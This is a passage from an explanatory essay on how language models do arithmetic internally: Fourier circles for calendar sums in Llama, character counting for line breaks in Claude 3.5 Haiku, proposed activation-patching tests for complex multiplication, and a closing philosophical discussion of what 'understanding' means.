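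Patching also shows that when the model gets a question about months wrong, it has often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but patching can reveal the correct sum, 30. Among the month questions it answered incorrectly, 63% of patches revealed the right sum. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts the sum into a month.

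### Steering with the circles for ordinary numbers

If the model adds months as ordinary numbers, it should use the same Fourier features for them as for other sums. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like those in earlier helix fits. None of these periods matches the 7 days in a week, the 12 months in a year or the 24 hours in a day.

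*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, breaks 6+8 into separate sums on these circles. The sum, 14, is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. A sum of 4, which would mean April, gives the same three results, so the model needs a longer period or some other record of size to tell 4 from 14. On the circle of period 20, for instance, 4 is at 72° and 14 is at 252°.

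The periods may also explain why some patches gave 114 instead of 14. The numbers 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle, as 95 and 195 do on GPT-J's helix. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are always small.

They then used the probes to steer the answers. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so the model should answer July. Moving the sum's point on each circle to the position for 6 should change the answer to June. On average, these edits shifted probability to the intended months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had trained the probes only on ordinary sums. Results for single prompts were less consistent. Steering mostly worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January".

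Goodfire had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get these effects. It says the steering proves that the model calculates with the circles, but concedes in a note that this enlargement leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". The note is more accurate. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the circles as predicted, but not that circles of natural size determine the answer. At ten times that size, the model may be in a state it never reaches on its own. The patches between tasks used activations of natural size, so they are better evidence that the model computes 14, but they don't show how it represents that number.

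### Twenty-eight neurons that add

To see how layer 18 adds, Feucht and colleagues selected the MLP neurons whose output has a large component in the directions that hold the answer. Using a threshold chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. With the same test, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

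They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the layer. The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover steps of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

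The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to the arithmetic. The rest of the model also does some of it, since every other layer was intact in both experiments and accuracy without the 28 was still far above guessing. When only the 28 were active in this layer, the extra errors in ordinary addition came mostly from problems with two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

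Llama's MLP neurons are gated, which means that each one multiplies two numbers. A neuron has three learned vectors, g, u and d. If h is the vector that enters the MLP, the neuron adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d,\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to x for large positive inputs and to zero for large negative ones. The vector d sets the direction of the neuron's output, and the two dot products set its size and sign.

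For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one dot product that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours added. For example, one neuron's gate, g·h, is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other dot product, u·h, is active when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. In the other 11 neurons, both dot products depend on both inputs, as they did in all 28 neurons for ordinary addition.

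Each neuron has one of the six periods, and its output vector lies largely in the plane of the matching circle. The model adds the neurons' outputs together, so no single neuron has to compute the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to a vector at about 72°, the position of 2 on that circle, and those of the period-5 neurons to one at about 144°. Two period-2 neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

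Gated neurons are well suited to complex multiplication. If g·h were a cosine of one input and u·h a cosine of the other, the neuron would produce one of the four products that the Clock needs on each circle, apart from SiLU's distortion. A neuron in which both factors depend on both inputs could supply the same products, much as the squaring neurons do in He and colleagues' theory. The neuron that responds to multiples of 5 looks more like an entry in a lookup table, but a table of remainders modulo 5 would need 25 entries, and the researchers found only six neurons of period 5, so those six must jointly produce the result in some way. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' outputs add up to a vector at roughly the right angle, but they don't show which formula the neurons follow, so it remains open whether Llama uses a Clock on these circles.

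Weekdays fit the account least well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into ordinary sums, the results were 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, as though the model counted Monday as 5. But steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, and they say they don't understand the model's numbering. The two counts may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and they steered weekdays only on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10 and 0 are the same point.

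The researchers studied only one model, so their result doesn't show how Mistral, for example, uses its own circle of months. They also tested only questions that ask for a later day, month or hour, not questions such as "what month is four months before July?" or questions about how many months lie between two dates.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does calculate with the curves on which it represents its inputs. The model's task was to decide where to break lines in text of a fixed width, with no explicit numbers. In one example, the lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum." with its full stop and the space before it, needs ten more, so the model should start a new line.

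This takes several steps, because the model's input is a list of tokens without their lengths in characters. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, work out how much room is left, and compare that with the length of the next word.

A few attention heads in the first layer roughly count the characters in the current line. One of them attends to the last line break for the first four tokens or so of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output estimates the number of tokens times their average length of about four characters, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads do the same over different ranges. Five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding the next layer's heads raises this to 0.97.

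The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variation in the average activations. A straight line also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, so such a curve is easy to mistake for a line. The curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinct without ever larger activations.

The model finds the room left on the line by comparing this curve with a similar one for line width, which it represents at line breaks. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, make this comparison by taking the dot product of a query and a key. The query comes from the current character count and the key from the width at an earlier line break. The head's weights shift one curve relative to the other, so the dot product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line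 break when the current line is nearly full.

If the curves consisted exactly of circles, this would be the arithmetic of the Clock's scoring step. Suppose that a count i is at angle wi on a circle and a width k is at angle wk. The head's weights could turn the count through a fixed extra angle wε. The dot product of the two points would then be

$$\cos\big(w(i+\varepsilon-k)\big),$$

which is largest when k is ε more than i. The fixed turn is the only addition to the Clock's version. Gurnee and colleagues show that a curve made of Fourier components allows this kind of shift, while most curves of similar shape do not. Such components describe the model's curve well but not perfectly, explaining at most 10% less variance than the best choice of the same number of dimensions. One reason for the gap is that the model represents larger counts less precisely.

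One boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Together, several heads with different offsets represent the number of characters remaining as a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions. Towards the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations, and it scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks in real text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

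The researchers tested several of these steps by changing the model's activations. Removing the six dimensions that represent the character count made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum." example, they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model started a new line. Replacing the values in the two dimensions that represent the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

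Knowing how the heads count also let the researchers disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some counting heads also attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in listings of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted @@ into the example, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line reliably. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had a smaller effect. The most disruptive ones tended to come from code and to draw the counting heads' attention away from the line break too.

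The interventions show that the model uses the character count and the number of characters remaining. The evidence for how it gets from the first to the second comes mainly from the boundary heads' weights. The model multiplies the two curves by these weights, so they are more direct evidence than a circle in a plot. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles uncertainty in its count, or deals with a next word that takes up several tokens.

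### Reading from a circle and calculating on it

Editing a point on the month circle or the character-count curve changes the model's answer, which justifies saying that the model reads the month or the count from that shape. Gurnee and colleagues could make a stronger claim about line breaks, because the boundary heads' weights act on the curves to produce the comparison.

The corresponding claim fails for months in Llama. The model takes its input from the month circle but does not use that circle to add. It seems to add on circles that it also uses for ordinary sums. The evidence is that the model distinguishes 3 from 15, which a calculation on the month circle could not do because both numbers fall at the same point. Without this test, the visible circle and the successful edits would have been equally consistent with the wrong explanation, that the model adds on the month circle.

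## How to tell whether a model uses the complex plane

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows how a language model multiplies complex numbers. Three searches of preprints found no study that traces a model's calculation on a+bi problems or on Gaussian integers (complex numbers whose two parts are whole numbers), though so few searches could easily miss a paper. We can still work out from earlier results on ordinary arithmetic which methods a model might use and which experiments would distinguish them.

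### The direct evidence

The closest work, *From Symmetry to Invariance* (2026), is about learned representations of finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The integers modulo 113, used in Nguyen's experiment, form a finite field that already contains a number whose square is −1. No integer squares to −1 modulo 7, so one can add i, as with the real numbers, and get 49 numbers of the form a+bi. They multiply by the usual rule, so (3+2i)(1−4i) is 11−10i, which is 4+4i modulo 7.

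A small transformer that learned this multiplication table would be a useful intermediate case, but it could not test for polar form. All 48 nonzero elements are powers of a single element, so a discrete logarithm would turn their multiplication into addition on a circle, without a separate modulus.

The only evidence for language models is test scores. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 5,062 undergraduate problems, each in three versions with different numbers. Only 51 of the problems are in complex analysis, which covers series and residues as well as complex arithmetic. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best average on these, 75.2%, and got all three versions right for 33 of the 51. Qwen2-Math-72B, an open model specialised in mathematics, also got 33, and Llama 3 8B got 7. These models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. They could write up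 to 2,048 tokens before answering, so their scores don't show what a model can calculate without written working.

*CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on programming. Nine models had to write 106 standard linear-algebra routines, some for real numbers and some for complex ones. Every model was correct less often on the complex routines, by about 8 percentage points on average. (The paper gives this figure for ordinary x86 processors but cites the chart for another kind.) Processors generally have no single instruction for complex multiplication, so a program must handle the real and imaginary parts separately. DeepSeek V4 Pro instead called a complex-multiplication instruction that does not exist, and its program failed to compile. Mistakes like this reflect gaps in programming knowledge. When such a program works, the processor does the arithmetic, so the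 result doesn't show how the model would multiply two complex numbers itself.

### Three ways to get 11−10i

A model could answer (3+2i)(1−4i) by the rectangular rule, by the polar rule, or by recalling something from its training data. Each method should leave different values in the activations and lead to different mistakes.

| Method | Values along the way | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
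| Rectangular | Products 3, −8, −12 and 2 | −5−10i if it loses the sign of i²; 9−10i if it takes 2·4 to be 6 |
| Polar | Arguments 33.7°, −76.0° and −42.3°; moduli 3.61, 4.12 and 14.87 | 12−9i if the argument is 5° too high; 12−11i if the modulus is 10% too large |
| Recall | Features specific to the expression | The answer to a similar but more familiar problem |

In the rectangular method, the real part depends on two of the products and the imaginary part on the other two, so a single error usually makes only one part wrong. An error in the polar method gives the point the wrong angle or the wrong distance from zero, which tends to change both parts.

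If researchers looked for the four products and could not find them, the model might still be using the rectangular method, because there is a way to do it with three:

$$c(a+b)=5,\qquad a(d-c)=-15,\qquad b(c+d)=-6.$$

The real part is the first minus the third, 5−(−6) = 11, and the imaginary part is the first plus the second, 5+(−15) = −10. Programmers use this trick where multiplication takes a lot of computation. A network might learn it or another variant during training.

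The polar method needs more precision as the answer gets larger. An error of δ radians in the argument moves a point at distance r from zero by about rδ. To guarantee rounding to the right whole numbers, the model has to keep δ below 0.5/r. That limit is about 1.9° for 11−10i, which seems achievable, but 0.009° for (34+27i)(58−46i) = 3,214+2i.

The modulus, or size, has to be equally precise. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from a model's activations. In Mistral 7B, the probes' median error was about 2.3% on simple artificial prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. An error of 2.3% in the modulus would not change 11−10i after rounding, but it would change 3,214 by about 74. A model may represent numbers more precisely than a linear probe can read them, but a model that used only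 the polar method should still do badly on large answers.

This suggests a test that doesn't require access to activations. The product (100+i)(100−2i) is easy in rectangular form, since the four products are 10,000, −2, −200 and 100, and the answer is 10,002−100i. A polar calculation would need the answer's argument to within 0.003°. If a model gets many problems like this right without writing out its working, it is probably not relying on angles.

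Recall is most plausible for expressions that textbooks repeat, such as (1+i)² = 2i or (3+2i)(3−2i) = 13. Changing one sign should reveal recall. A model that answered 13 to (3+2i)(3+2i), which equals 5+12i, would probably be recalling the answer to the familiar problem.

Powers of i are an unusual case because they repeat every four steps: i, −1, −i, 1. To find iⁿ, a model needs only the remainder of n after division by 4. If it stored this remainder as a Fourier feature of period 4, its coordinates would be cos(90°·n) and sin(90°·n), which are the real and imaginary parts of iⁿ. The circle representing ordinary whole numbers would then also be a circle in the complex plane. However, a lookup table with four entries would work equally well. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for every period from 1 to 150, and 4 is not among the periods they list as reliably recovered.

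### High powers

The advantage of polar form is clearest with high powers. The number 1+i has modulus √2 and argument 45°, so its eighth power has modulus (√2)⁸ = 16 and argument 8 × 45° = 360°, which makes it 16. Expanding (1+i)⁸ in full takes nine terms, with coefficients 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1. The real part is 1−28+70−28+1 = 16, and the imaginary terms cancel.

A model that answers 16 for (1+i)^8 may not have used angles. It could have squared three times, which gives 2i, −4 and then 16, and it may well have memorized 2i. Patching could distinguish the two methods. The sixth power of 1+i is −8i, which has modulus 8 and argument 270°. Suppose researchers copy only the argument from a run on the sixth power into a run on the eighth. A model that uses polar form should then answer −16i. If they copy only the modulus, it should answer 8. A model that squares repeatedly has no separate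 argument or modulus to copy, and copying its whole result would give −8i.

The polar method loses this advantage for most other bases. The argument of 2+i is about 26.565°, and (2+i)⁸ is −527−336i, with modulus 625. The final argument would have to be within 0.046° of the true value. Raising to the eighth power multiplies any error in the starting argument by eight, so the model would need the starting argument to within 0.006°. Repeated squaring gives 3+4i, −7+24i and −527−336i without any rounding. Researchers looking for a polar method should therefore start with bases such as 1+i, whose argument is a simple fraction of a full turn.

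### Rotations that designers build in

Researchers who look for rotations in a language model will often find some that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Rotary position embeddings, which many models contain, are complex multiplication in the literal sense. They treat each pair of coordinates in a query or key as one complex number. In the notation of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *iFairy*, a query coordinate q at position m becomes qe^{imθ}, and a key coordinate k at position n becomes ke^{inθ}. The angle θ is fixed for each pair of coordinates. To compare the two, the model multiplies the conjugate of the query by the key:

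$$\overline{q\,e^{im\theta}}\;k\,e^{in\theta}=\overline{q}\,k\,e^{-im\theta}e^{in\theta}=\overline{q}\,k\,e^{i(n-m)\theta}.$$

The conjugate reverses the first rotation, so only the difference between the positions remains. The real part of this product is the ordinary dot product of the two rotated pairs, which a model with real weights computes. The attention score therefore depends on how far apart two tokens are, not on their absolute positions.

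The Clock algorithm scores candidate answers with the same formula, but its angles represent numbers, while those in a rotary embedding represent token positions. Changing the 3 in (3+2i)(1−4i) to a 7 would therefore not change the angle by which that token's key is rotated. Putting a sentence before the problem would change it, even though the argument of 3+2i would still be 33.7°.

Complex weights don't show whether a model uses the complex plane to calculate with numbers either. Wang and colleagues built a language model in which every weight is 1, −1, i or −i. Training rounds each weight to whichever of these is nearest in direction, so one with argument 33.7° becomes 1 and one with argument 56.3° becomes i. Multiplying by i turns a+bi into −b+ai, so the model can use swaps, sign changes and additions instead of multiplying by weights. Each weight takes two bits, and Wang and colleagues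 report better results than with earlier two-bit methods.

The model has no particular head start on a+bi problems. Two learned tables supply the real and imaginary parts of each token's embedding, and nothing in the design connects the token 3 with the complex number 3+0i. The attention scores also reduce to real arithmetic. With subscripts for the real and imaginary parts, the score for a query q and a key k is

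$$\mathrm{Re}(\overline{q}\,k)=q_{\mathrm{re}}k_{\mathrm{re}}+q_{\mathrm{im}}k_{\mathrm{im}},$$

which is the dot product of two real vectors of twice the length.

*Language as a Wave Phenomenon* provides causal evidence that a network can depend on phase, the angle of a complex value. In its model, PRISM, all these values have modulus one. Disrupting the phases severely damaged performance, while preserving them largely maintained it. But those phases carry information about text in general. To show that a model uses the complex plane for complex arithmetic, researchers would need evidence that some internal angle follows the argument of a complex number in the prompt.

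### Why a probe can't decide

A probe could recover a complex number's argument exactly even if the model never uses it. Suppose that a model stores 3+2i in rectangular form, with 3 along one direction and 2 along another. A circular probe, like the one Levy and Geva trained for digits, could compute the argument, 33.7°, from those two coordinates.

A linear probe for the cosine of the argument would also do well. If the numbers fill a disc around zero evenly, the real part alone explains 8/9, or 89%, of the variance in the cosine. Conversely, if the model stored the cosine and sine of the argument, with the modulus elsewhere, a linear probe for the real part would also explain 89% of the variance. Without noise, the difference between 89% and 100% would identify the form the model uses, but noise in a real model could easily hide that difference.

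A model can also fail to use information that a probe finds. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7×10² or 580 is larger. Classifiers trained on the models' activations identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models themselves, given one worked example, answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, and Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number.

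Their probes for size also transferred poorly between notations. One trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of 0.56, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A probe for the argument of 3+2i should therefore also work on 2i+3. If it failed, it might be tracking the position of the digits. Failing to find a representation of the argument would also be weak evidence that the model lacks one, since a researcher can look in the wrong basis, as Furuta and colleagues did with multiplication.

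### A patch that separates the methods

An interchange intervention can distinguish the rectangular and polar methods if the two would give different answers. Suppose researchers run a model on (3+2i)(1−4i) and replace one property of the first factor with its value from a run on (4+6i)(1−4i). The number 4+6i has argument 56.3° and exactly twice the modulus of 3+2i, so every combination in the table has whole-number parts.

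| Copied from 4+6i | First factor becomes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3+2i | 11−10i |
| Real part | 4+2i | 12−14i |
| Imaginary part | 3+6i | 27−6i |
| Argument | 2+3i | 14−5i |
| Modulus | 6+4i | 22−20i |
| Whole number | 4+6i | 28−10i |

Changing the first factor's argument to 56.3° and keeping its modulus at √13 gives 2+3i. The product is then (2+3i)(1−4i) = (2+12)+(−8+3)i = 14−5i. Each row's answer has a different real part, so the first number the model writes is enough to tell the predictions apart.

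The result depends on where the researchers apply the patch. If they replaced the activations for the token 3 with those for 4 in an early layer, the model should answer 12−14i whatever its method, because the edit would effectively change the question. The early edits to the circle of months had the same weakness. The token 3 also can't hold the argument, since the model processes tokens from left to right and has not yet reached the 2. Researchers have to look for the argument starting at the token 2 or later and continue through the layers in which the model multiplies.

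At each position and layer, researchers can use distributed alignment search to look for directions that hold one property. If h is the activation in the original run and h′ the one in the other run, the patched activation is

$$h+R\,(R^{\top}h'-R^{\top}h),$$

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along these directions and leaves the rest alone. If the model stores complex numbers in rectangular form, there should be directions that exchange the real part alone, but none that reliably exchange the argument alone. If it converts them to polar form, there should be a stage at which the argument and the modulus can each change without the other.

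The edit must copy the argument from storage rather than calculate it. When Feucht and colleagues steered answers with circles, they measured a point's distance from the centre and moved the point to a new angle at ten times that distance. If someone made a similar edit in the plane where a rectangular model stores a and b, but kept the original distance, 3+2i would become 2+3i. The model would then answer 14−5i, as the polar method predicts, but only because the researcher had converted the number to polar form.

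Exchanging properties of the factors shows how the model stores them, but researchers need to patch the intermediate results to find out how it multiplies them. If a model calculates four products, they could replace 2·(−4) = −8 with 6·(−4) = −24 from the other run. The real part of the answer would become 3−(−24) = 27, and the imaginary part would stay at −10. Replacing the factor's imaginary part, 2, with 6 would also give 27, but it would change the imaginary part of the answer to −6. A model normally writes the two parts in separate forward passes, so researchers would have to patch both passes and check both numbers.

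Another comparison is between (3+2i)(1−4i) and (−2+3i)(−4−i), which both equal 11−10i. The second problem rotates 3+2i a quarter turn counterclockwise and 1−4i a quarter turn clockwise. A polar model would compute the same total argument and modulus for both problems, so copying these values from one run to the other should change nothing. A rectangular model would compute different intermediate products, since the product of the real parts is 3 in the first problem and 8 in the second. Copying the 8 into the first problem should change the real part to 8−(−8) = 16 and the answer to 16−10i.

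The tests have to include numbers with different moduli, because for two points on the unit circle, the rectangular rule and adding angles are the same calculation by the angle-sum identities, and patching could not distinguish them. A network that adds angles would probably multiply cosines and sines to do it, as Nanda and colleagues' network does. For general complex numbers, a network's method would count as polar if it first separated the modulus from the argument and then processed each independently.

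### Controls

Distributed alignment search chooses R to make the patches succeed, so researchers have to test R on numbers left out of training. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 directions for months and 16 for hours, and usually got the best result with the most directions. With that many directions, the search might fit individual pairs of numbers. For complex numbers, researchers could leave every argument between 30° and 60° out of training, and in another experiment every modulus in some range. Patches should still succeed on the omitted numbers if R picks out a plane that holds the cosine and sine, but not if the search has only memorised pairs.

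The test set should also include pairs other than those like 3+2i and 2+3i, where changing the argument has the same effect as swapping the two digits. The numbers 8+i, 7+4i, 4+7i and 1+8i all have modulus √65, so replacing the argument of 8+i with that of 7+4i gives 7+4i, which has whole-number parts but isn't 8+i with its digits swapped.

Another control is to shuffle the arguments randomly among the numbers and repeat the search. Any success with the shuffled labels shows how much the search can achieve by fitting noise. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network gives a similar baseline.

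Another control comes from the symmetry between i and −i. Both square to −1, so replacing i with −i everywhere turns one correct calculation into another. For example, (3+2i)(1−4i) = 11−10i becomes (3−2i)(1+4i) = 11+10i. *From Symmetry to Invariance* concerns the counterpart of this symmetry in finite fields, called a Galois symmetry. Representing arguments clockwise instead of counterclockwise should not count against the polar hypothesis, but the model has to treat both factors the same way. If it reversed the argument of 3+2i and not that of 1−4i, the total would be −109.7° and the answer −5−14i. Losing the sign of i² also gives a real part of −5, so only the imaginary part distinguishes the two mistakes.

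Every correct method has this symmetry, so passing the test is not evidence for the polar method over the others. A model that solves many problems but fails on their mirror images probably relies partly on recall or has trouble with minus signs.

Researchers also have to stop the model from writing out its working, because otherwise it could read the products from the text. It might even write that 3+2i has modulus √13 and argument 33.7°, because its training text contains worked examples in polar form. This would show that it can follow the polar method in writing, but its activations might still represent 3 and 2 separately at every step. The experiment therefore needs a model that can answer such problems without written working and whose activations researchers can access.

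*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) recommends working out at least one exact algorithm and its hardest cases in advance, then trying to disprove the proposed explanation. The paper applies this to 46 small transformers that add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits, where the hard cases are long chains of carries and borrows. Researchers could do the same for complex multiplication by training small networks on a+bi problems. They could also build one network by hand to use the rectangular rule and another to use the polar rule, then check whether their tests correctly identify which rule each network uses before applying the tests to a language model.

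### How far to trust a successful patch

Some researchers doubt that interventions can identify a network's algorithm at all. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can match practically any network to any algorithm if there are no limits on how they translate activations into variables. For example, if a model stores a complex number a + bi as a and b, a researcher could read both, convert them to polar form, change the angle, convert back and write the new coordinates into the model. Every such edit would succeed, so the model would appear to use polar form.

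One response is to allow only linear directions, as in the formula with R, and to require that the patch work on new numbers and fail on an untrained network. This rules out the trick in the example, because no fixed set of directions can do the conversion. But a model might store the argument along a curved path that linear directions can't isolate, and the test would miss it. A successful linear patch is therefore stronger evidence for polar form than a failed one is against it.

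Makelov and colleagues identified a problem that can arise even with a single direction. Suppose that one coordinate of the activations follows the argument but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read a second coordinate, but it is always 0 in normal runs. Let the activation be (1, 0) in the original run and (3, 0) in the other, and let the search pick the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the runs along the diagonal is √2, so the patch adds

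$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(1,1)$$

and the activation becomes (2, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value that it had in neither run, and the answer may change. It would look as if the model used the first coordinate, although the patch had only pushed the second into an unusual state.

Researchers can check for this illusion by patching each coordinate separately and by comparing the patched activation with those from normal runs. But one can split almost any direction in a real network into a part that varies more and a part that affects the output more, so such a split doesn't prove that a result is an illusion. The evidence is stronger if the same directions also work on a task that wasn't used to find them. For example, Feucht and colleagues steered calendar answers with probes trained only on ordinary sums. For complex numbers, directions found with products should also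 work in questions about quotients or powers, or about which of two numbers has the larger argument.

More generally, passing tests may not show that an explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and found that several incompatible explanations could pass the same tests. Researchers also disagree in practice, as Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues do about how networks handle permutations.

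For a+bi problems, this makes it harder to find the one true description, but interferes less with ruling methods out. The same patch can't produce both 14−5i and 12−14i, so an explanation that predicts the wrong answer fails. Rectangular methods that use three products might remain hard to distinguish from those that use four, but neither kind treats a number's argument (its angle) as a separate variable.

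The patch might give 14−5i in only some cases, much as Levy and Geva's edits to single digits often missed the intended answer. Such a mixed result would be harder to interpret. The model could use rectangular products for small numbers, recall common cases, and use angles for powers of 1+i. It could also store numbers in both rectangular and polar form, so that changing the argument in one place left the old real and imaginary parts elsewhere. Researchers would need to report success rates separately for each kind of problem and try changing both forms together.

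Besides patching, researchers could find the neurons that combine the two factors and check what they multiply, as Nanda and colleagues did with their small network. In a rectangular model, these neurons would together produce ac, bd, ad and bc at their full size. In a polar model, the corresponding products would be the same for 3+2i and 6+4i, because doubling a number leaves its argument unchanged.

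## What the mechanisms say about understanding

Even if researchers worked out exactly how a language model gets 11−10i from (3+2i)(1−4i), people would still disagree about whether it understands complex numbers, partly because they use "understand" in different senses. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the main positions but, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, offers no definition of its own. At least four senses matter for complex numbers.

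| What "it understands complex numbers" may mean | Example | What the mechanism could tell us |
|---|---|---|
| It answers reliably | It gets products right that were not in its training data | Which problems it is likely to get wrong |
| It has a compact general procedure | It calculates ac−bd and ad+bc for any factors instead of storing answers | Whether it has such a procedure |
| It connects the algebra with the geometry | It uses multiplication by i to find the corners of a square | Whether both kinds of problem depend on the same internal representation |
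| It grasps what the symbols mean | For the model, "3+2i" is about a number | Disputed |

Reliable answers are the easiest of these to check, but they can be misleading. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers found that words such as "not" were clues to the right option. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing.

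Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as dependent on compressed models of causes, such as Newton's account of the planets, which replaced Ptolemy's many epicycles. They ask whether a huge system of correlations that worked equally well would count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. In a 2022 survey they cite, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Most of the work on arithmetic circuits came later, and it has made the choice between correlations and compact models less clear-cut, because Nanda and colleagues' network learned a compact procedure from examples alone.

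### Following instructions without knowing their subject

Searle argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the book to send back good answers, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running the same program, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

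The same story works for complex numbers. A clerk who has never heard of them receives slips of paper with four whole numbers. He is told to multiply the first by the third and subtract the product of the second and fourth, then to add the product of the first and fourth to the product of the second and third. For 3, 2, 1 and −4 he writes 11 and −10. He has only done school arithmetic, though people outside might think he knows about complex numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described something similar in 1948, a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play.

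The clerk could instead follow instructions to look up two lengths and two angles, multiply the lengths and add the angles. He would then be using polar form, but would know no more about complex numbers than before. Searle's argument therefore applies equally to every circuit researchers might find, so no discovery about circuits could support or refute it.

One objection to Searle's argument is that the whole system might understand even if the clerk does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, in the chess example, the system of person, manual and paper might be playing chess even if the person is not. It also describes a thought experiment in which Cole imagines that each neuron in his brain is conscious. None of these neurons would understand English, and they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who did. What a part understands is therefore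 a poor guide to what the whole understands. This objection weakens Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that any particular system understands anything.

Mathematics may also be easier for a model to understand than ordinary language. Mitchell and Krakauer report the view that a model can't understand the word "tickle" because it has never felt one. But people have never felt the number i either, and they seem to know it largely through its relations to other things, such as i² = −1 and the fact that multiplying by i is a quarter turn in the complex plane. If so, lacking a body is less of a handicap in mathematics, and it matters more whether a model has the right relations between its representations.

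### Understanding in degrees

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as a grasp of connections, so researchers can look for it inside a network. The paper distinguishes three levels. Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that responds to the same thing under different descriptions. For a complex number, that could be a feature that responds to 3+2i, 2i+3 and the point (3, 2). State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and tracks changes, as a small transformer does when it follows the pieces on an Othello board from a list of moves. Principled understanding requires a procedure that generates a whole class of facts.

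Their main example of principled understanding is Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113. In their view, the network replaced a list of memorised sums with one procedure, which uses trigonometric identities and gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the circuit stops changing when training ends. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new rule while solving a new problem.

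They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, as evidence that language models are weaker at fluid understanding. That evidence soon became less convincing, because later models have done much better on the first version of the puzzles.

The addition network is "principled" if that means having a compact general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz also say that understanding lets one handle new circumstances and counterfactual questions, which the network can do only to a much smaller extent. The only new circumstances it can be given are more sums of the same kind. Its inputs can't express a question about subtraction, let alone one about why the procedure works.

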